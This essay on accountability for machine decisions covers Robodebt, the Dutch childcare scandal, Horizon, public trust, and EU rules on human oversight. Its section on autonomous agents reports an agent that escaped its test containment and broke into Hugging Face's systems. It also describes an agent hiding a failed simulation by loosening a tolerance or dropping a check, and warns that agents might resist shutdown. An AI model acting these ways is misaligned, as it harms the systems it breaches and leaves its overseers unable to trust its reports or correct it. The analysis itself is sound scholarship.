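When a machine helps make a decision, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly refuses a claim. A company wrote the software, another agency supplied the data, a manager chose the settings and an official signed the refusal, so each can blame the others. The official may not have known about the fault, because the company keeps the list of known errors. If she had four minutes for the claim, she had little choice but to approve the refusal. And when the claimant asks for reasons, she can only repeat what is on her screen.

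Mistakes also become harder to put right when they affect more people. A fault in the software can harm everyone who applies, not just the claimants a single careless official deals with. The more people a fault harms, the more organisations stand to lose by admitting it, so they have the strongest motive to deny the most damaging faults.

### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for harm a machine causes. People are responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it does. But some machines keep changing their behaviour as they learn, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control it. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

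The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system protects the technology in a similar way, by taking the blame even if she had little control over what the system did. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but US accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

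Matthias's account of who deserves blame and Elish's account of who gets it could both be right about the same accident. If nobody deserves the blame, people may still blame whoever was closest. The accounts conflict only over what people higher up knew. If a manager or an engineer understood the danger and could have acted, there was no gap in responsibility, and the operator took the blame for someone else's decision.

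The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that people decide who will be responsible for a machine when they design and adopt it, so technology does not create gaps in responsibility by itself. People can also refuse to use a machine that nobody can answer for. An organisation could settle in advance who must test the machine, who must act on complaints and who must pay for mistakes. If nobody is responsible afterwards, the organisation probably never assigned those duties.

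Three scandals allow a test of these claims, because official inquiries established what people inside the organisations knew.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed and she couldn't explain why, she usually received a demand for repayment.

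This method fails for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. To clear herself, she may have to find payslips from years ago.

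In 2023 a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on who had decided this. Officials devised the scheme to save money, and ministers approved it. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet left out this advice. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, who presented the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects the finding.

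Others had later chances to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so his rulings stayed unpublished, and it kept using the method against people who had never heard of the rulings. The government gave up the method in November 2019, five years after the lawyers' advice and shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

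By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It announced refunds in 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Those responsible faced much milder consequences. A public service investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left.

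### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid working parents a childcare benefit in advance, and parents paid part of the cost themselves. For years, officials treated a missing payment or signature as grounds to reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had underpaid by a few hundred euros could owe tens of thousands.

From 2013, the office used a risk model to choose which applications an official should check. The model was trained on past cases and used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, a practice the data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials saw which applications the model had selected but not why. Other families came under suspicion without the model, because a team of officials had targeted their entire childcare agency.

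Many people had a chance to stop the recoveries. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. That August the national ombudsman criticised the group's treatment. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing recoveries until October 2019.

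A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the next election and led the next government. That same January, prosecutors decided not to prosecute the tax office. The state promised each wronged family at least €30,000, then took years to work out who qualified and what further losses to cover. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister in charge of this work.

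### The Post Office and Horizon

British post offices began using Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover any shortfall it showed. The Post Office investigated many of them for theft or false accounting and prosecuted most of the cases itself, so the supposed victim chose whom to charge and what evidence to disclose.

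City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that prosecutors brought cases against about 1,000 people, 236 of whom went to prison. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first part of his findings in July 2025. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that Williams was satisfied that both senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the earlier version of Horizon could make errors. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what they went through.

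Engineers at Fujitsu knew about the bugs, and the Post Office's lawyers learned of them. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The convicted subpostmasters did not see this advice until 2020. By then more than 500 subpostmasters had jointly sued the Post Office, and a High Court judge had ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The subpostmasters settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous. The first people convicted had waited about 20 years for their convictions to be overturned.

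Redress was still incomplete in 2026. City AM reported that more than £1 billion had been awarded by June 2025, and Payne reports that about 10,000 people can claim. Williams criticised the Post Office's "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to making offers. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, described the process in April as still slow and adversarial, and blamed the Post Office's own approach more than its lawyers.

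No criminal trial of those responsible is close. Later in 2026, police said they were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). They had hoped to send files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but had only 135 of the 210 investigators they said they needed. The police budget for 2026/27 was up to £19.3 million, while the Post Office had paid a single law firm £86 million by 2024 (Computer Weekly, *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*).

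### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a 1984 Act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and the older common-law presumption applied again. In practice, the defendant now has to find the fault, usually in a system that the other side controls.

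Lee Castleton's case shows how hard it is to prove that a computer system is wrong. He phoned the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls at his branch. When the Post Office sued him, he could not afford a lawyer and could not prove that its accounting system, Horizon, was wrong. He lost in 2007, and a £321,000 bill for the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him.

As with airport alarms, a computer can be right almost always and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose that in one month an accounting system shows false shortfalls at ten of 10,000 branches, and that someone steals money at two others. The system gives the correct result for 99.9% of branches, but ten of the 12 shortfalls are false. Prosecutors look only at the 12, so a presumption based on the system's general reliability would mislead them badly.

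Sources disagree about how far the presumption caused the Horizon convictions. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist reports knowing of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. DIGIT reports that the government attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. EMM Legal's *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* likewise blames lawyers and companies that failed in their duties. These are good reasons to doubt that abolishing the presumption would be enough. But it can influence a case without anyone quoting it, because it affects what prosecutors think they have to prove and what defence lawyers think is worth contesting.

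The old rule also had a weakness, since a court once accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working. A better rule would have to give defendants access to error logs and to someone who can interpret them. In March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

That debate was about an amendment to replace the presumption with a test of reliability. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the sponsor withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India all restrict computer evidence more tightly and that their criminal courts still function. He also asked for changes to the civil rules, which would have covered Castleton's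 case. The bill has since become law, and the main measures listed in the Ministry of Justice's *Victims come first in new justice law* do not include any on computer evidence.

The Post Office, meanwhile, was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the Post Office "seems to be carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong". The government had already agreed to compensate Capture's victims.

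### Where the blame went

None of these failures depended on advanced AI. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and Horizon was accounting software. The Dutch risk model was more sophisticated, but people chose to include nationality and to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error.

The scandals fit Elish's account better than Matthias's. In each, the authorities first blamed the person with the least control, and those higher up faced questions only years later. There was no responsibility gap, since lawyers had warned the Australian government, the Dutch tax office and the Post Office. But Matthias was writing about machines that their makers cannot predict, so three scandals involving mostly simple systems cannot refute him.

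Elish's crumple zone is an operator, such as a pilot or a safety driver, but it should also include the people a machine assesses. They can be blamed for its errors too, particularly when they have to prove it wrong. The welfare recipients and the Dutch parents did not operate the systems that assessed them. Subpostmasters were both operators and subjects, because they used Horizon every day and were accused on the basis of its data.

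Johnson's reply is also only partly right. Organisations did create these failures, as she would expect, but many of the duties that might have prevented them already existed. Officials had to follow the law and prosecutors had to disclose evidence, but some didn't. Assigning duties in advance helps only if somebody outside the organisation can find out when people neglect them. Carney's rulings had little effect partly because few people could read them.

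### How people blame machines

Public anger over the Horizon scandal pushed Parliament to act, and the police set up their national investigation a few months after the television drama about the scandal. If people are less angry when a machine does the harm, the harm may take longer to put right.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. According to Gaskell's *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*, more than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States took part. They felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and were less likely to consider the company legally liable. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

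Discrimination by an algorithm may cause less outrage because people see machines as having no motive to be prejudiced. One of the studies supports this explanation, because participants were angrier when male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. Some outrage therefore returns when people can see a human motive behind the software. Among more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, however, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm.

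A later result challenges this explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Both findings can be true, since people can believe a machine is sexist without being outraged by it. But if the newer finding is right, something else must explain the lower outrage. Perhaps people see little point in being angry with a thing that cannot feel ashamed. The 2022 work was a conference poster that gives few details, so it is weaker evidence than the eight published studies.

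When a human and a machine share control, blame tends to fall on the human. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about fatal crashes that a driver and an automated car could each have prevented. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the driver more than the car, as Elish would predict. Hidalgo and colleagues, by contrast, found that delegating work to AI moves responsibility up the chain of command. The findings may differ because people can blame a driver who is at the wheel, but may look to the company when there isn't one.

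All these participants judged invented cases, and they were usually given the facts. People who read about subpostmasters in 2005 had only the Post Office's version, in which the subpostmasters were thieves and the software was not at fault.

### Consequences that do not reach an agent

The three scandals involved software that followed fixed steps or picked out cases for people to check. An AI agent can choose and carry out a series of actions itself. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this removes a safeguard institutions take for granted. People with authority know before they act that they could lose their job or reputation over a bad decision, which makes them more careful. An agent has no career to lose, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, that prospect does not influence it when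 it acts.

Suppose a shortcut saves an employee £100 worth of effort, but getting caught would cost him £50,000 in lost earnings. He has a reason to avoid the shortcut if the chance of getting caught is above 1 in 500. A machine with nothing to lose faces no such penalty, so raising the chance of discovery does not deter it. Its training may still steer it away from the shortcut, but training is a separate safeguard that can fail on its own.

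DeBardeleben, of the US research laboratory Los Alamos, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could finish the job by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the check that revealed the problem. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her reputation. The agent may be able to predict that the change will hide an error, but it would not have to bear the consequences.

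DeBardeleben accepts that companies should be liable for their machines, as they are for autopilots and medical devices, but points out that liability mostly comes after the harm. It protects people beforehand only if it leads the company to limit what the agent can do and to have someone or something other than the agent check it. Laws that require human review have a similar purpose.

DeBardeleben's main recent example is the July 2026 incident in which an agent OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, and nobody directed them individually. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, had reduced its tendency to refuse and had relied on containment that failed. He holds the people who set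 those conditions responsible, as Johnson would.

The scandals suggest that DeBardeleben's contrast between people and machines is too sharp in practice. The officials and executives involved had careers to lose, yet many carried on, perhaps because consequences seemed remote or because admitting a fault seemed more dangerous than hiding it. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people is often weak and unfair, and claims only that it exists before they act.

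One could try to give agents something to lose, such as their continued operation. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being switched off or hide its defects. The Post Office also had something to lose, its reputation, and for years it insisted in court that Horizon worked.

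## What machine decisions do to trust in human institutions

People who learn that a welfare agency's software has wrongly accused thousands of claimants may lose trust in the software, the agency or the whole government. If the software works well, people may trust the agency more or feel they need it less. Three hypotheses describe these effects.

According to the substitution hypothesis, people who distrust officials turn to machines instead. The officials' institution then loses users and public support, which weakens it further. If the hypothesis is right, support for machines should be highest among people who trust officials least, and trust in officials should keep falling as machines spread.

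According to the spillover hypothesis, a machine's failure lowers trust in the institution that uses it. Trust in that institution should therefore fall after a publicised failure, and trust in other institutions may also fall, but by less.

According to the repair hypothesis, people who consider an institution biased or corrupt will trust it more after it adopts a machine that decides consistently. If so, trust should rise mostly among people who felt the institution had mistreated them.

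Substitution and repair both start with distrustful people preferring a machine, so a survey that finds this preference supports both equally. They differ in who gets the credit afterwards. A driver who distrusts the police and gets a fair ticket from a camera may conclude that the police have become fairer, which is repair, or that the city needs fewer of them, which is substitution. In the hiring studies by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, people gave companies less blame and less credit when an algorithm acted. If people judge public bodies the same way, spillover and repair will both be weaker than the effect of similar conduct by officials.

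### Accepting an unwelcome decision

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authorities listen to them, treat them with respect and give neutral reasons. He calls this procedural justice. In the 1980s he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Whether they considered these authorities legitimate depended more on how fairly the authorities had treated them than on whether they had got what they wanted.

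Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, divide procedural justice into how an authority reaches its decision and how it treats people. The first includes whether the authority is neutral, transparent and trying to be accurate. People can infer from both where they stand in their community, which may be why a rude official who makes the right decision can still cause lasting resentment.

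Interviews can't fully establish that respectful treatment makes people trust the police, since someone who already respects the police may remember an officer as more polite than he was. Experiments have had mixed results. Drivers in Queensland thought better of police who followed a respectful script at roadside breath tests than of police who ran the tests as usual, but a similar trial in Scotland lowered drivers' satisfaction.

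A machine can apply the same criteria to everyone, which is much of what people mean by neutrality, although the criteria may be unfair. It can also give reasons for its decisions, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its decision.

Giving people a hearing is harder. Software can record everything a claimant says, at any hour and without hurrying her, but that is of little use to her if nothing she says can change the result. Showing respect may be harder still, because polite words take a machine no effort. The undergraduates who considered an AI's feedback less genuine once they knew its source seem to have felt this. But the Philippine applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally on fairness, so being interviewed by a machine may be enough for some people when a human makes the decision.

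### Experiments on public decisions

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, of a Max Planck Institute in Bonn, recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read three stories. In the first, the police were deciding whether to search everyone in a small part of a city for weapons. In the second, a school was choosing students by their chances of graduating. In the third, an immigration officer was placing refugees where they were likely to find work.

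The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four procedures, which stayed the same in all three stories. Participants rated its fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) without learning the outcome. The average ratings were these:

| Procedure | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides without a machine | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
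| Machine advises, human always does own analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Machine advises, human usually just follows it | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine decides alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants rated the machine on its own as the least fair procedure, but every procedure scored above the scale's midpoint of 4. In the police story, the machine scored about the same as the officer, but only because participants rated the officer lower than the other human decision-makers. The machine's rating was slightly lower in that story than in the other two.

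These results partly support the repair hypothesis. Replacing an unpopular decision-maker with a machine did not make the procedure seem fairer, but letting the decision-maker consult one raised the fairness rating by 0.51 points. The same change added 0.29 points for refugee placement and only 0.14 for school admissions, where the difference could easily be chance. A machine may therefore help most where people already doubt the officials, provided that the officials still examine each case themselves. However, the study did not measure trust in the police, which is different from seeing a procedure as fair.

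Participants also rated the human who usually just followed the machine about as highly as the human who decided without one, even though the story made clear how little he contributed. Machines could therefore gain real authority over decisions without much public objection, as long as an official keeps the formal right to decide.

Expected accuracy only partly explains the pattern. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for how accurate participants thought each procedure was, the advantage of a careful human assisted by a machine over a human alone shrank by more than half, but the machine's disadvantage shrank by only about a sixth. Better accuracy figures alone would probably not make people comfortable with a machine that decides by itself.

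Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review other experiments in which people preferred the machine. In Miller and Keiser (2021), Black participants who saw a picture suggesting that the local police department employed too few Black officers preferred red-light cameras to a police officer. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. This conflicts with the school admissions result above, perhaps because students have been through admissions themselves. Both findings are consistent with either repair or substitution, since neither shows what happened to trust in the police or the university.

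*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) measures trust in government itself. In this experiment, 1,198 people each considered decisions about tax, welfare and bail. For each decision, they read about either a human decision-maker or an AI system described in one of four ways. One description was positive. The others emphasized the government's dependence on the system, how hard it is to assess its decisions or how hard it is to contest them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

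The positive description raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control, while the descriptions of risks lowered both. Efficiency may therefore increase trust in a government while still leaving people feeling that they have less control over decisions. The drop in trust is also some evidence of spillover, because it affected people's view of the government in general. But participants had only read about risks, and a real failure might have a larger or different effect. Across all versions, 49% of answers favoured less use of AI by the government and 19% favoured more.

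### Losing a vote

A machine can also help people make decisions together. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people to accept a collective decision that went against them.

Researchers recruited 181 Americans online, and about half first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives, work and political views. Later, everyone voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half, some of whom had done the interview, also explored a display of the people interviewed. The display arranged these people by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support each proposal, and participants could listen to recordings of their experiences. Everyone then learned the result of the vote, which the researchers had arranged to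 go against them every time.

Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77, both fairly large effects. It also seemed to raise their willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though this result is less certain. It did not change their support for the policies, and they still disagreed with the decision.

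The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on trust. It also seemed to reduce the benefit of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among those who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost. People may therefore be more disappointed by an agency's decision against them if it first invited them to tell their stories.

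The researchers chose which people to include in the display so that it matched each result, and participants came to trust a majority that did not exist. One participant had suspected that the percentages were invented, but hearing their own voice in the display convinced them that the profiles were genuine. A government could use the same technique to win consent for a decision it had already made. Each group had fewer than 50 people and no real policy was at stake, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

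### Trust in chatbots and politicians

The best-known evidence for substitution comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project. *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds of these surveys, with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. Its main finding is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in a round with 1,052 participants, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. These figures seem to come from two separate questions, so they don't show how many people trusted their chatbot more. The share who trusted their chatbot but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody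 trusted both.

If trust in chatbots and trust in officials were unrelated, 42% of people (58% of the 72% who didn't trust officials) would trust only the chatbot. The substitution hypothesis predicts a higher share, because people who distrust officials should be especially likely to trust chatbots. A lower share would suggest that some people are more trusting than others in general. Researchers could check the actual share using the project's published data.

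The trust figure also varies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports 50% among 3,076 participants across three rounds. If one of those rounds produced the 58%, the other two must have averaged about 46%.

The result was less striking when people were asked more directly whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Either 37% or 38% agreed, depending on the report. People can also believe this without wanting AI to govern.

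The project describes its sample as representative of the world, but 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly, so they were probably much keener on AI than most people. The comparison also favours the chatbot, because people choose their chatbot and can stop using it, while many have a representative they voted against. Representatives also make unpopular decisions, such as raising taxes, that chatbots don't.

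People trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's results for the year, 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. The wording may account for part of this gap. According to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the survey asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but whether companies "do what is right". Still, other polling confirms that the industry is unpopular. Laughlin's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 categories that Morning Consult tracks, and reports that trust is falling while use rises.

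None of these surveys shows that chatbots cause distrust of politicians. People distrusted politicians long before chatbots existed, and someone who has given up on her representative may ask a chatbot for help because nobody else answers. To test the second half of the substitution hypothesis, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give a chatbot to a randomly chosen group and see whether that group contacted officials less than others did.

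The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* finds that trust in parliaments is most strongly associated with the belief that they balance the interests of different regions and groups, which only 36% of respondents think they do well. Satisfaction with administrative services is more weakly associated with that trust. A survey of this kind can't establish causation, but if these links are causal, using software to issue permits faster will raise trust in parliament less than showing that parliament considers everyone's interests.

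### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania put the repair hypothesis into practice in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. Rama gave it the task of making public tenders completely free of corruption.

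He reasoned that a machine has nothing to gain from a bribe. According to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, he said that Diella "has no personal interests" and doesn't need to be paid. Procurement had produced many scandals, and Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, so the government also had a strong reason to be seen fighting corruption.

Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to be ministers, so Diella's legal status differs from that of other ministers. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, which leaves the formal authority with him. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional. According to MIR Online, the government did not intend to leave procurement to Diella alone. At the time of the announcement, Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*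 noted that the government had given no details of how people would supervise the system or prevent manipulation.

It is unclear how much Diella has done since. *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, in the Czech magazine Respekt, reported in 2026 that Diella assesses public contracts as well as advising citizens. But in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated statement from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister describes bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. Both accounts could be true if she made the statement in late 2025, but if she made it in 2026, the goal is autumn 2027, about two years after Diella received the title.

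The government has used Diella to present its policies. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video message in which the avatar introduces a new system of centralised procurement. Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

Accusations against the people behind Diella have damaged the case for it. 24 ore's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created the system is under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula's (2026) *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* calls Diella a smokescreen for diverting public money. An investigation does not prove guilt, but the accusations matter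 even if nobody has tampered with Diella, because a machine can make a body look honest only if people believe that the body's suspected members don't control it.

Even a machine that compared bids fairly would leave some opportunities for corruption. Officials could still write a tender's requirements to suit a favoured company, and bidders could still agree their prices in advance. Someone also has to set the machine's criteria for comparing bids, and whoever controls them could distort every tender, rather than only those a single corrupt evaluator handles.

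Much of the evidence on how the public received Diella consists of social media comments, where some Albanians predicted that even Diella would become corrupt and that the stealing would continue. Such comments tend to come from people with strong opinions. The number of companies bidding for each tender would be a better test, because firms have more reason to bid when they expect a fair contest. That number should rise if Diella makes procurement more trustworthy. If the government introduced the system in some areas before others, researchers could compare the number of bidders in areas with and without it.

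### Trust after Robodebt and the Dutch scandal

Spillover should be easiest to see after a large and well-publicised failure, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. National surveys measured trust before and after both, but other events make the changes hard to interpret.

The Australian Election Study, a survey after each federal election, found that 25% of voters in 2019 and 30% in 2022 thought people in government could be trusted. Trust therefore rose over the same period in which Robodebt's failure became public and the government abandoned its method and announced refunds. Trust might have risen further without the scandal, since the pandemic and the election of a new government just before the second survey may also have affected it.

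Statistics Netherlands found that the share of the Dutch population that trusted parliament fell from roughly half in 2020 to roughly a quarter in 2022. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, so the timing fits spillover well. But trust had been unusually high in the first year of the pandemic, and the following two years brought lockdowns and the longest coalition talks in Dutch history. Trust in parliament is also an indirect measure, because if spillover occurred, the tax office should have lost the most trust.

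Researchers could separate the scandal's effect on trust from that of these other events by comparing people it harmed with similar people it did not. Suppose that trust in the tax office fell from 50% to 20% among parents who had to repay their benefits, and from 50% to 40% among parents who received the same benefit without trouble. The pandemic affected both groups, so the extra 20 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of how much trust fell because of the recoveries among parents who had to repay. The comparison would miss any trust people lost just from hearing about the scandal, which could account for some of the second group's 10-point fall. It also couldn't separate the effect of the risk model from that of the officials' all-or-nothing recoveries.

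## Rules and designs meant to keep a person in charge

Most laws about machine decisions require a person to take part, in order to prevent failures like Robodebt. They differ in when that person steps in and how much she has to do. Such a law can fail even if organisations obey it, because the person may not change any decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

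An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the decision, so that one company's software produces a score and another company's employee acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions.

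The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender has formal authority over the loan. A German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score from the credit agency SCHUFA was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and banks generally don't know how it calculates the scores.

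The ruling does not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 99% of people with low scores clearly relies strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 70% may not. By the court's reasoning, the software in Polish job centres probably made decisions too, because staff changed fewer than one in 100 of its results. A national law could still have authorised those decisions.

In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the claim. The case began when a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month.

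In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the violations but appealed the fine. It maintains, according to NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems*, that it never permanently removed such drivers without human review, so the appeal may depend partly on what counts as review. In an earlier case brought by drivers, Amsterdam's appeal court found in 2023 that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic.

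If the fine is upheld on appeal, other companies will have a strong reason to take Article 22 seriously. But the fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022, so some of the drivers waited eight years for it.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

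Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as those above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that by focusing on developers, the Act neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't stop a benefits office from giving officials four minutes for each claim. The Act requires the office to assign competent, trained overseers but sets no minimum time for a case.

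The duty is also hard to enforce, because an official who approves a wrong recommendation may have trusted the machine too much, or may have looked carefully and still been misled by the case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. Finding out whether people press a system's stop button when they should requires a trial, since a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

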